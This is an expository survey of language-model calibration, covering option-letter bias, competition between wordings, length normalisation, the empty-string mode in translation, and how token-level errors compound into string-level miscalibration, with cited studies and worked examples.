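The probability a model gives an answer depends partly on the answer's letter, when it should depend on the content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models, including many base models. They drew 1,000 MMLU questions whose right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. The base model Llama-30B chose A for 34.6% of them, B for 27.3%, C for 22.3% and D for 15.8%. Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every right answer to A, and fell to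 41.2% when they moved every right answer to D. The later Llama-2-70B was much more stable, with accuracies between 61.5% and 68.6%.

These preferences could come from the letters or from the positions, since A always comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test, so that B might mark the third option, and removed them in another. They measured the bias by how much the model's success rate varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points in the usual format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so the letters were the main cause for this model. Removing them reduced the bias in most other models too, but Llama-30B still had a pronounced preference for certain positions.

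Removing the option letters usually made the answers less accurate, because the tester then had to compare the length-adjusted probabilities of the written options instead of reading a single letter. Worked examples did not fix letter bias either, since Llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five.

These figures may overstate the effect on calibration. For example, a model that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 on every question will always choose A. If each letter is correct equally often, though, all four probabilities are within one percentage point of the true frequency. A slight preference can decide many answers when a model is unsure, so the share of questions on which it chooses A is a poor measure of how far its probabilities are off.

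Pooling the answer letters in one calibration chart can also hide letter bias, because too much confidence in A and too little in D can cancel out. A separate chart for each letter would reveal the problem. Kadavath and colleagues show one only for D, on ordinary MMLU questions, where calibration was far better than with "none of the above". Zheng and colleagues did not test the same models. P(True) may have a similar weakness, because "True" is always option (A) in the prompts that Kadavath and colleagues print. A preference for A would therefore raise the scores of both right and wrong answers.

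One correction is to ask each question several times with the options in different positions, and then average the probabilities for each answer. If every option appears once under each letter, a four-option question takes four runs. Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which assumes that the observed probability splits into two factors:

observed probability ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the answer

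The method estimates the model's preference for each option letter from a small sample of questions with rearranged options, then divides it out of the probabilities on the remaining questions. Suppose a model's preferences for A to D are 0.35, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.16. If it gives exactly these probabilities on some question, the correction turns them into 0.25 for each option, because they reflect only the letter preferences. The method needs no answer key, but it assumes that the preference for a letter does not depend on the option's text.

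The problem persists in newer models and can be severe when there are many options. On a banking task with 20 options in the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), averaging over rotated option orders raised Granite-3.3-8B's accuracy from 66% to 81%. Combining rotation with a correction for label preferences and a fitted temperature lowered its ECE from 0.29 to 0.05. The fitted temperature may account for much of that improvement, so the figures do not show how much of the error came from the labels.

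The order of a test's options can also distort results. In the version of TruthfulQA used in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score, and one that favored "A" would get an inflated score. Shuffling the options before scoring letters removes this advantage.

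### Newer base models

Recent studies of openly available base models mostly confirm the result for letters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six such models on MMLU with lettered options and no worked examples. In a separate test, it presented each of the four options alone and measured P(True). The table gives the results of both tests.

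| Base model | Accuracy (letters) | ECE (letters) | ECE of P(True) | Brier score of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

When models answered with letters, their confidence and accuracy differed by 4 to 10 percentage points on average, a measure called expected calibration error (ECE). Gemma 3 4B got half the questions wrong but had an ECE of only 0.062. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers all four options, but some of their scores for post-trained models are higher than that calculation could produce, so the figures for letters probably use only the top choice.

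*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar values for three base models with about 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, the ECE was 0.021 for Llama 3.1, 0.031 for Qwen3 and 0.053 for Ministral 3. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the values were 0.036, 0.061 and 0.135. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.066 in one study and 0.021 in the other, although both used questions from the same source. Differences of a few hundredths between models may therefore come from the prompt or the selection of questions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) also found that multiple-choice answer probabilities were highly calibrated for most models. The clear exceptions were post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

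Whether a model can be tested at all can depend on the prompt. Müller and colleagues had to exclude the base version of Gemma 3 27B because none of the four answer letters ever appeared among its 20 most probable tokens with any of their prompts. The same model answered 73% of the questions correctly in the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, so the failure probably lay in the prompts or the software. A poor result for a base model may therefore reflect the way it was tested.

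These studies give less support to the idea that larger models are better calibrated. In the table, the larger model has a slightly lower ECE for letters in the Llama and Qwen3 families, but a higher one in the Gemma family. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration hardly depended on size for open-ended questions when answers were grouped by meaning. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Lettered questions may be different because the model must match each letter to its option, a skill that the smaller models in the 2022 study may have lacked.

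The kind of question seems to matter more. Müller and colleagues tested base, post-trained and reasoning models, and found substantially higher ECE on mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions than on MMLU. Difficulty alone cannot explain this, since a model that can only guess can still be calibrated if it gives each of four letters a probability of 0.25. The result is also hard to reconcile with the good calibration on LogiQA in 2022. One possible explanation is that multi-step problems followed directly by an answer letter are rare in training data, and the case for calibration is weakest for rare text.

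P(True) for single options is much less reliable than the letter probabilities. Three of the six base models in the table have an ECE between 0.13 and 0.19, perhaps partly because three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, compared with half in the test by Kadavath and colleagues. The two Gemma models have low ECEs, but their P(True) contains almost no information about which options are right. Since one option in four is right, a model that gave every option 0.25 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. Gemma 3 4B does no better than that Brier score, and Gemma 3 27B does only slightly better. Of the six models, only Llama 3.1 70B is both well calibrated and informative.

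Separate judgements can also be inconsistent. Only one of the four options is right, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Dividing by the total for all letters ensures this, but nothing does when the model judges each option in its own prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that, for post-trained models with the proposed answer in the user's message, these separate confidences added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on how they asked for the confidence.

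## Why the probability of a full answer is not the probability that it is right

When a model answers in free text, the probability it assigns to its answer is the chance that it would write exactly those words. The chance that the answer is right can be very different. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.45, "It's Paris" 0.25 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.20. The remaining 0.10 goes to wrong answers. The three correct wordings have a total probability of 0.90, but the most likely one has a probability of only 0.45.

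These numbers can all be correct. If 45% of comparable texts answer with the single word "Paris", then 0.45 is the correct probability for that string, but it is a poor measure of confidence that the answer is Paris. If a test consisted of such questions, and 0.90 were a calibrated confidence in the meaning, the most likely string would be right 90% of the time. Using its probability of 0.45 as the confidence would therefore give an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.45.

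Rescaling can't always fix this. Suppose the same model answers a question about Australia with "Canberra" at 0.60 and "Sydney" at 0.40, and uses no other wordings. "Canberra" has a higher string probability than "Paris", although the model is much less sure of it. Someone who double-checks the answer with the lower probability would check "Paris", the answer the model is more sure of. Differences in wording can therefore harm discrimination as well as calibration, and rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't fix the harm to discrimination.

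### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice tests in which the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. One question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model that hasn't seen the list will put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not an option, so "Whirlpool bath" may get less probability than "Puddle". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the right option reads "U.S. of A."

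Their correction divides the probability of each option by its probability after a generic prompt:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic prompt)

For the bath question, the generic prompt is just "? the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic prompt, while "Puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0002. Their scores are 200 and 20, so "Whirlpool bath" is chosen. The score, a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the probability of a phrase, so a phrase is no longer penalized for being rare. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, chose the right option under three scoring rules. OpenBookQA and ARC Easy contain school science questions, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the best continuation of a passage.

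| Test | String probability | Length-normalised | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The PMI score did best on most of the tests in the study, but it hurt results on ARC Easy and HellaSwag. To look for more direct evidence that wordings compete, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the scoring in COPA, a test about causes and effects, so that the model rated the same string under each option. With no competing wordings, all the scoring rules did well. The PMI score can still only rank the options, because there is no way in this method to turn a value such as 200 into a confidence.

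Better accuracy could also have causes other than reduced competition. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, therefore set out to measure the competition itself. They define it as the probability that goes to unlisted wordings of the options:

competition = Σ [P(any wording of the option) − P(the option as listed)]

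Nobody can list every wording of an answer, but the unlisted wordings can't have more total probability than the model gives to all unlisted strings. We can use this limit to check whether competition between wordings of the same answer could have changed the model's choice. Suppose the model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their total with "puddle" would be only 0.45, so the model would still choose "whirlpool bath". However, 0.55 may understate its confidence in the right meaning, which would be 0.65 if the 0.10 belonged to words like "bathtub" instead.

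Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested the effect of listing the options in the prompt, which Kadavath and colleagues' format comparison had not settled. Across six models and three tests, listing the options greatly increased the probability that the models assigned to them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of post-trained models' choices on any test.

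Putting more probability on the options did not always improve accuracy. For two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, accuracy fell substantially when the prompt listed the options. The list shows a model which words to use, but the model may still be unable to pick the right option. The PMI score helped when the prompt omitted the options, but it generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing them. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the PMI score is too low for answers that fit many questions, because those answers get a high probability after the generic prompt. These experiments measured accuracy and did not test how the list affected calibration.

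### Length

Suppose a model has a 0.21 chance of starting its answer with "The capital of France is", and then gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Lyon" 0.05. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" then has a probability of only 0.21 × 0.95, or about 0.20. This is low almost entirely because the model is unlikely to answer with a full sentence.

The probability of a full answer is the product of its token probabilities, so each additional token lowers it, even if that token adds no doubt about the answer. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this puts a topic label such as "Business & Finance" at a disadvantage against a one-token label in classification. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which stops an answer from losing merely because it is long. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how strongly a model favours a given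 answer.

The table applies it to the answers about France, counting each word as one token.

| Answer | Words | Probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| It's Paris | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 6 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| The capital of France is Lyon | 6 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Normalisation reverses the order of the three right answers. It also scores the wrong sentence about Lyon, which the model would write once in a hundred attempts, slightly above "Paris". The four scores add up to 2.17, so they can't all be probabilities of what the model will write, because it can give only one of these answers at a time. They aren't probabilities of being right either, since the three right answers mean the same thing but have different scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume*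 (2026) reports that its uncertainty measure loses part of its theoretical interpretation under normalisation, because the normalised value is no longer the probability that the model samples a given response. The measure still worked well in practice, which is possible because a score can be useful without being a probability.

The sentence about Lyon scores well because five of its six words are easy to predict once the sentence has started. In real text, too, the token "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &", so averaging favours the long label that the product penalised. A response's average can therefore rise simply because the response is longer. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the average log probability of a token rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth, which multiplies a typical token probability by about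 1.16 if the logarithms are natural.

*Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2024) found that the later tokens of a code summary had very high probabilities and were overconfident, while the earlier tokens were better calibrated. The paper shows two summaries with almost the same average confidence, 0.82 and 0.81. The first left out information from the programmer's original comment, and the second closely resembled it. After few-shot prompting and rescaling, the scores were 0.42 for the first and 0.87 for the second.

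Normalised scores also depend on how the vocabulary divides words. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using a model in which "himself" takes two tokens while the other reflexive pronouns take one. It concludes that normalisation replaces one length bias with another that depends on the tokens. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested both length normalisation and the PMI score on models that answer questions about images. Each method improved accuracy when the right option was shorter and reduced it when the right option was longer, so the average gain was small or negative.

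### When the likeliest string is empty

Researchers in machine translation ran into these problems before large language models became common. A translation system assigns probabilities to strings the same way a language model does, and the obvious way to find the best translation is to look for the most probable one. Checking every string is impossible, so most systems use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few most probable beginnings at each step.

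Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to find the most probable translation with certainty. Adding a token never raises a string's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than some complete one. They tested it on a system that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

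Beam search with ten candidates missed the most probable string for 57.7% of the sentences, and these misses made the system usable. Its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, while the most probable strings scored 2.1. A larger and better model still gave the empty string the highest probability for 25.8% of the sentences.

Suppose a translation model gives the end-of-sentence token a probability of 0.001 at the start, so it would produce an empty translation once in a thousand attempts. Suppose also that its best real translation has 30 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7. The probability of that translation is 0.7 to the power of 30, or about 0.00002, so the empty translation is roughly 45 times as probable, even though non-empty translations have a total probability of 0.999. An error of 0.001 at the first token would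 hardly show up in a test of next-token calibration, but it is enough to make the empty translation the most probable single output.

Stahlberg and Byrne also tried to correct the lengths. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were still far too short. Length normalisation produced translations of about the right length, but on the roughly half of the test set where they could run this search, the top-ranked translations scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. They describe length normalisation as a heuristic with no probabilistic justification.

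In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) showed how widely neural translation models spread their probability. They drew 10,000 translations of each sentence from an English–French model, which together covered only 24.9% of the total probability. The 200 best translations from beam search covered 22.4%.

Ott and colleagues found good calibration for groups of translations, even though single translations had low probabilities. For each sentence, they added up the probabilities of the 200 strings from beam search and checked whether the human translation was among them. The totals closely matched how often it was. For example, when the strings for a sentence had a total probability of 0.3, the human translation was one of them about 30% of the time.

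Part of the spread was still a mistake. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French overlapped by 44.5 BLEU on average, while two samples from the model overlapped by only 28.6. Ott and colleagues also traced where some of the probability went. Between 1% and 2% of the "translations" in two standard training sets are copies of the source sentence, so they trained models on data with known shares of copies. When the share was low, the models produced too few exact copies. They also produced partial copies, which did not occur in the training data, and exact and partial copies together matched the true share. A model can therefore give a string too little probability even when its total for similar strings is right.

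### Samples as a fairer test

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the most probable string is a poor basis for judging a model. When thousands of translations are acceptable and each has a tiny probability, which one is most probable is nearly arbitrary. They instead judged their models by random samples, on translation between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala.

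The empty string was rare. Among 1,000 samples per test sentence, it appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of the sentences, depending on the languages. For those sentences, it appeared an average of 1.2 times in the 1,000 samples. On text like the training data, samples were about as long as human translations and used similar words and word orders. Beam search output differed more from human translations and was usually too short.

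For 46.7% of the English sentences in a news test, all 1,000 samples of the German translation were different, so counting repeated strings couldn't identify a best one. Eikema and Aziz instead chose the sample that most resembled the others, using 30 samples per sentence. An empty string has almost nothing in common with the rest, so it can't be chosen. Averaged over all six translation directions on the test sets, this method scored 28.8 on an automatic measure of quality, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for single random samples.

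Single samples scored low, so the result is only limited evidence in the models' favour. The samples had realistic lengths and vocabulary, but many were worse translations than those beam search found. Together with the excess spread that Ott and colleagues measured, this suggests that the models give non-negligible probability to poor translations as well as to the many good ones. Still, the samples show that an absurd most likely string doesn't imply an absurd model. Similarly, in the France example, a probability of 0.45 for the best string is compatible with 0.90 for the right meaning.

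### Tasks with fewer acceptable strings

If competing wordings are a main cause, the problem should shrink on tasks with few acceptable outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* by training the same kind of network to translate and to correct grammar. In grammar correction, where a faulty sentence has only a few natural corrections, the most probable output had 40% of the probability on average. Beam search with more than ten candidates always found it, and larger beams did not reduce quality.

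Their study also helps to separate the effect of wording from that of length, which is hard because long sentences have more possible translations. They measured each sentence's ambiguity by how much its human translations or corrections differed. Among sentences of similar length, the 100 best outputs tended to have a lower total probability when the sentence was more ambiguous, so ambiguity seems to have an effect beyond that of length. Over the whole German test set, the rank correlation between ambiguity and this total probability was −0.53.

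Semantic parsing, which turns an instruction into a program such as a calendar command or an SQL database query, allows a test that is closer to calibration. A program has far fewer equivalent wordings than a sentence, and a tester can run it to check whether the result is right.

In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) tested models on four such datasets. T5-small had a token-level ECE of 0.013 on SMCalFlow, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, and 0.076 on the SQL dataset Spider. All the models they trained on SQL were overconfident. Spider has much less training data, but reducing SMCalFlow to the same size raised its ECE only to 0.024. Restricting the number of right strings evidently did not guarantee calibration, even for single tokens.

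For whole programs, they used the lowest or the average token probability as the confidence instead of the product. The lowest was better calibrated for two of the three models on SMCalFlow. BART-large had an ECE of 0.06 with the lowest probability and 0.17 with the average, and T5-large had 0.08 and 0.18. They suggest that a program's many predictable symbols outweigh the one doubtful choice in the average. Length normalisation has the same weakness.

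In SQL, different wordings of the same query still compete for probability to some extent. A query for "x > 0 AND x < 5" is equivalent to one with the two conditions swapped, but a comparison with the reference string would mark one of them as wrong. Such comparisons caused part of the overconfidence on Spider. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme ran one model's queries and compared the results instead, the model was still overconfident, but less so. The remaining overconfidence must come from confidence that did not fall far enough on queries that really were wrong. For T5-large, ECE was about twice as high on the hardest queries as on the easy ones.

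Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, tested the product by having Llama 3.1 70B, a post-trained model, score queries that another model had written. They judged each query by its results. The table gives the AUROC of each score. BIRD is a second, harder SQL dataset. For the score in the last row, the model chose between "SQL is correct" and "SQL is incorrect", much like the P(True) test.

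| Score | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.797 | 0.747 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.603 | 0.708 |
| Length-normalised (geometric mean) | 0.580 | 0.692 |
| Probability of "SQL is correct" | 0.804 | 0.796 |

On Spider, the product separated right from wrong queries far better than the length-normalised score, and nearly as well as asking the model directly. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it did much better than asking, at 0.785 against 0.489. This fits the explanation based on wording, because an improbable token in a query is more likely to be a mistake than a matter of style, so it should count in full. The penalty for length may also be useful here, because a longer query has more places for mistakes.

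The product of the token probabilities can rank answers well without being a calibrated confidence. Ramachandran and Sarawagi's main comparison gives the ECE of each score after a rescaling fitted to queries with known results. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) compared probabilities before and after rescaling, and found the original probabilities significantly miscalibrated in every experiment. For Llama 3.1 8B on Spider, rescaling reduced the ECE by 0.37. The original error was very large for a task with so few alternative wordings, but users can largely correct it if they have some labelled queries.

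### Three fixed strings

The clearest example is a task with a short, fixed list of possible answers. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave models logic problems whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown". Each prompt ended with an opening tag for the answer. An answer's full-string score was the product of the probabilities of all its tokens and those of the closing tag. Each answer was right for a third of the problems, so guessing would give an accuracy of 33.3%.

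On problems with unfamiliar words, the post-trained model Qwen3.5-9B scored 56.8% when Yan and colleagues compared only the first token of each label. When they compared the full strings, it scored exactly 33.3%, because it chose "unknown" for 999 of the 1,000 problems. The 4-billion-parameter version fell from 55.2% to 33.3% in the same way, while the 2-billion-parameter version was at chance under both rules. The full string adds only the rest of the label and the closing tag, so the probabilities of these later tokens must have cancelled the information in the first token's probability. The later probabilities carry little information about the logic of the problem, but they count just as much in the product.

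One problem shows how far such a score is from a confidence. The right answer was "true". The log scores were −3.49 for "unknown", −5.89 for "true" and −6.18 for "false", which correspond to probabilities of about 0.031, 0.003 and 0.002. The three permitted strings together had less than 4% of the probability. Dividing each probability by their total, as testers do with answer letters, would give 0.86 for the wrong answer "unknown".

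Neither length nor post-training explained the collapse. It was the same with length-normalised scores and persisted when all the labels had the same number of tokens. It also appeared in the base version of the 9-billion-parameter model, which reached 60.7% with the probabilities at the first label position but only 36.1% with full strings.

Yan and colleagues corrected much of the error by adding one fixed number to the log scores for "true" and another to those for "false". They chose the two numbers so that the model would give each answer equally often, which required no answer key and as few as 25 problems. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in everyday language, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 33.4% to 67.8%. Adding a constant to a log score multiplies the probability by a constant, so for fixed labels the PMI score of Holtzman and colleagues is a correction of the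 same form. Much of the error was apparently a constant preference for one string, and differences in the scores between problems still contained information about the right answer.

The effect varies between models and tasks. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.3% to 47.7% on ProofWriter, but the older Pythia 12B stayed at chance. On ANLI, which has deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen3.5-9B had no collapse to repair and scored 63.8% without correction. The method assumes that the tester knows how often each answer is right, which was easy here because the tests were balanced. Yan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the corrected scores would be calibrated. The correction was also incomplete. On the problems with unfamiliar words, it brought Qwen3.5-9B to 60.2%, while a simple classifier that read the network's internal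 state just before the answer reached 83.0%.

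## How errors in token probabilities combine over a sequence

Small errors in token probabilities can combine into a large error in the probability of a whole string. Even when a string's probability is exactly right, it can be a poor measure of confidence because it also depends on wording and length.

Multiplying token probabilities adds no error. The chain rule is an identity, so if every token's probability were exactly right given all the text before it, the product would be exactly right too, at any length. Real models' token probabilities contain errors, and good token-level calibration shows only that these errors cancel on average among tokens assigned the same probability, which is not enough to make the product right.

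### Calibrated tokens, miscalibrated strings

Suppose half of all texts are easy to predict and half are hard. A model's top choice for the next token is right 90% of the time in easy texts and 70% of the time in hard ones, whatever happened at earlier positions. The model can't tell the two kinds apart, so it gives its top choice a probability of 0.8 every time. Across all texts, the top choice is right 80% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these tokens.

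For a string of ten top choices in a row, the model's probability is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107

but such strings actually occur with a frequency of

½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.7¹⁰ = ½ × 0.349 + ½ × 0.028 = 0.188

The product is too low because it assumes that every token has an independent 80% chance of success, when successes cluster in the easy texts. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since the average of the tenth powers of two different probabilities is larger than the tenth power of their average.

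A model that used the preceding text to update its probabilities would avoid the error. After nine correct top choices, the text is probably easy, and the true chance that the tenth is correct is 0.88. If the model raised its probability step by step from 0.80 to 0.88, the product would be exactly 0.188. A string's probability is therefore reliable if each token's probability is right given the particular text before it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a condition of this kind for the claims in an answer. It derives a guarantee for the whole output from scores that are calibrated at every step, together with an independence assumption.

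Statisticians call the loss from the hidden difference between easy and hard texts *grouping loss*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Half of the group could all have cancer, while only 20% of the other half do. *Beyond calibration* splits the loss that miscalibration doesn't explain into grouping loss and a part that no predictor could remove. In the example of easy and hard texts, the Brier score of 0.16 is the sum of 0.01 from grouping loss and 0.15 from the part that no predictor could remove.

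A tester can find some grouping loss, which a pooled reliability diagram can't reveal, by dividing predictions with the same score into subgroups and comparing their accuracy. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this method and found grouping loss in pre-trained image and language classifiers, especially on data unlike the training data.

The model can also overestimate a string's probability. Suppose every ten-token text has five easy positions, where the model's top choice is correct 90% of the time, and five hard ones, where it is correct 70% of the time. The model again gives its top choice 0.8 at every position. The true frequency of ten correct top choices is then 0.9⁵ × 0.7⁵, or 0.099, slightly less than the model's 0.107. Token calibration is perfect in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the string's probability is too high or too low.

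### A small error in the same direction

A steady bias is easier to detect than grouping loss, but its effect also grows with sequence length. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.99 and the true probability is 0.98, the token-level ECE is only 0.01. After 100 tokens, the model's probability for the string is 0.366, while the true probability is 0.133. The table compares this bias with the example of easy and hard texts.

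| Tokens | Model, 0.8 each | Truth, easy and hard texts | Model, 0.99 each | Truth, 0.98 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.188 | 0.904 | 0.817 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.061 | 0.818 | 0.668 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 13 in a million | 0.366 | 0.133 |

A reliability diagram for tokens would show the steady bias, and replacing 0.99 with 0.98 would remove the bias for sequences of every length. However, a tester needs a lot of data to distinguish 0.99 from 0.98.

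For very long strings, ECE hides both kinds of error. At 1,000 tokens, the model with the steady bias overestimates a string's probability by a factor of about 25,000, but its estimate and the true probability are both below 0.0001, so they differ by less than 0.0001. Any model would get a nearly perfect sequence-level ECE on strings this long, because almost no particular string ever occurs. Researchers who study whole texts therefore compare other quantities, such as log probabilities or translation quality.

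### Early evidence from translation

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, measured token-level and sequence-level calibration in six publicly available translation systems. They gave the systems the true preceding tokens and used a version of ECE that covers the whole distribution and weights each token's error by its probability. This ECE ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%, and five of the six systems were overconfident. When the English–Vietnamese system gave tokens an average probability of 0.98, only 82% of them were right.

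The exception was a Transformer, the network design that later language models also use. Its developers had trained it to give the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, and it was slightly underconfident.

The worst errors were in the probability of the token that ends a sentence. When one English–German system gave this token a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time. These errors matter more than their share of the tokens suggests, because ending too early cuts off the rest of the translation.

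Kumar and Sarawagi use a two-token example to show how a small error can change the chosen string. The right output is "That's awesome", and the alternative is "It's ok".

| | Model's probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| "That's" | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| "It's" | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "awesome" after "That's" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "ok" after "It's" | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "That's awesome" | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| "It's ok" | 0.364 | 0.273 |

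The model correctly ranks "That's" first, but "It's ok" becomes the more probable string. A change in temperature can change which string is most probable because it changes how much one uncertain token counts against another, although it never changes the top choice for a single-token answer.

To correct the token probabilities, Kumar and Sarawagi fitted a temperature that varied with the token's original probability and with how widely the network spread its attention over the source sentence. They also lowered the probability of ending the output when the system had not yet covered enough of the source.

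They then tested whether the correction helped at the sequence level. Exact string probabilities were too small to be useful, so they compared two BLEU scores. Expected BLEU measures the overlap between the system's translation and 100 samples from its own distribution, which is the score the translation should get on average if that distribution is right. Actual BLEU measures the translation's overlap with a human translation. The table shows the token-level ECE in percent and the average gap between expected and actual BLEU, before and after the correction.

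| System | Token ECE before | Token ECE after | BLEU gap before | BLEU gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 9.8 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| English–German, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| German–English, older design | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| German–English, newer design | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| English–German Transformer | 2.9 | 1.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

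The correction changed only token probabilities, yet the sequence-level BLEU gap shrank in five of the six systems. Before the correction, these five ranked in the same order by token ECE and by BLEU gap. Much of their sequence-level error therefore probably came from errors in token probabilities. After the correction, the two rankings no longer matched, and the English–Vietnamese system had the highest token ECE but the smallest BLEU gap.

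The Transformer had the lowest token ECE and by far the largest gap. Its 100 samples were almost identical, so its expected BLEU was close to 100. The exact size of the gap is doubtful, because BLEU can't exceed 100 and this system's translations scored about 28, so the average gap should be at most about 72. Kumar and Sarawagi leave open why the samples were so similar.

Better calibration also made beam search more reliable. Translations usually get worse when beam search considers more candidates, because the search finds more strings whose probabilities are too high. When the number of candidates rose from 10 to 80, the four-layer English–German system lost 0.4 BLEU points without the correction and 0.1 with it. The correction reduced the loss in five of the six systems.

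These results may not carry over to current language models. The systems were small and trained on limited collections of translations, so their training loss gives only a weak reason to expect calibration. Even at the time, the results did not hold for every system. Kumar and Sarawagi found good token calibration in a seventh system, built with the same software as the one Ott and colleagues had studied.

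### Strings with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a direct test of string probabilities needs an artificial language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made one by training a medium-sized GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treating its output as the language. They could then compute the exact probability of every sentence. They trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the models' probabilities for 500,000 other sentences with the true ones.

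The new models gave most of the sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. The error almost disappeared for sentences in the training set after about five passes through the data, but it remained for new sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off.

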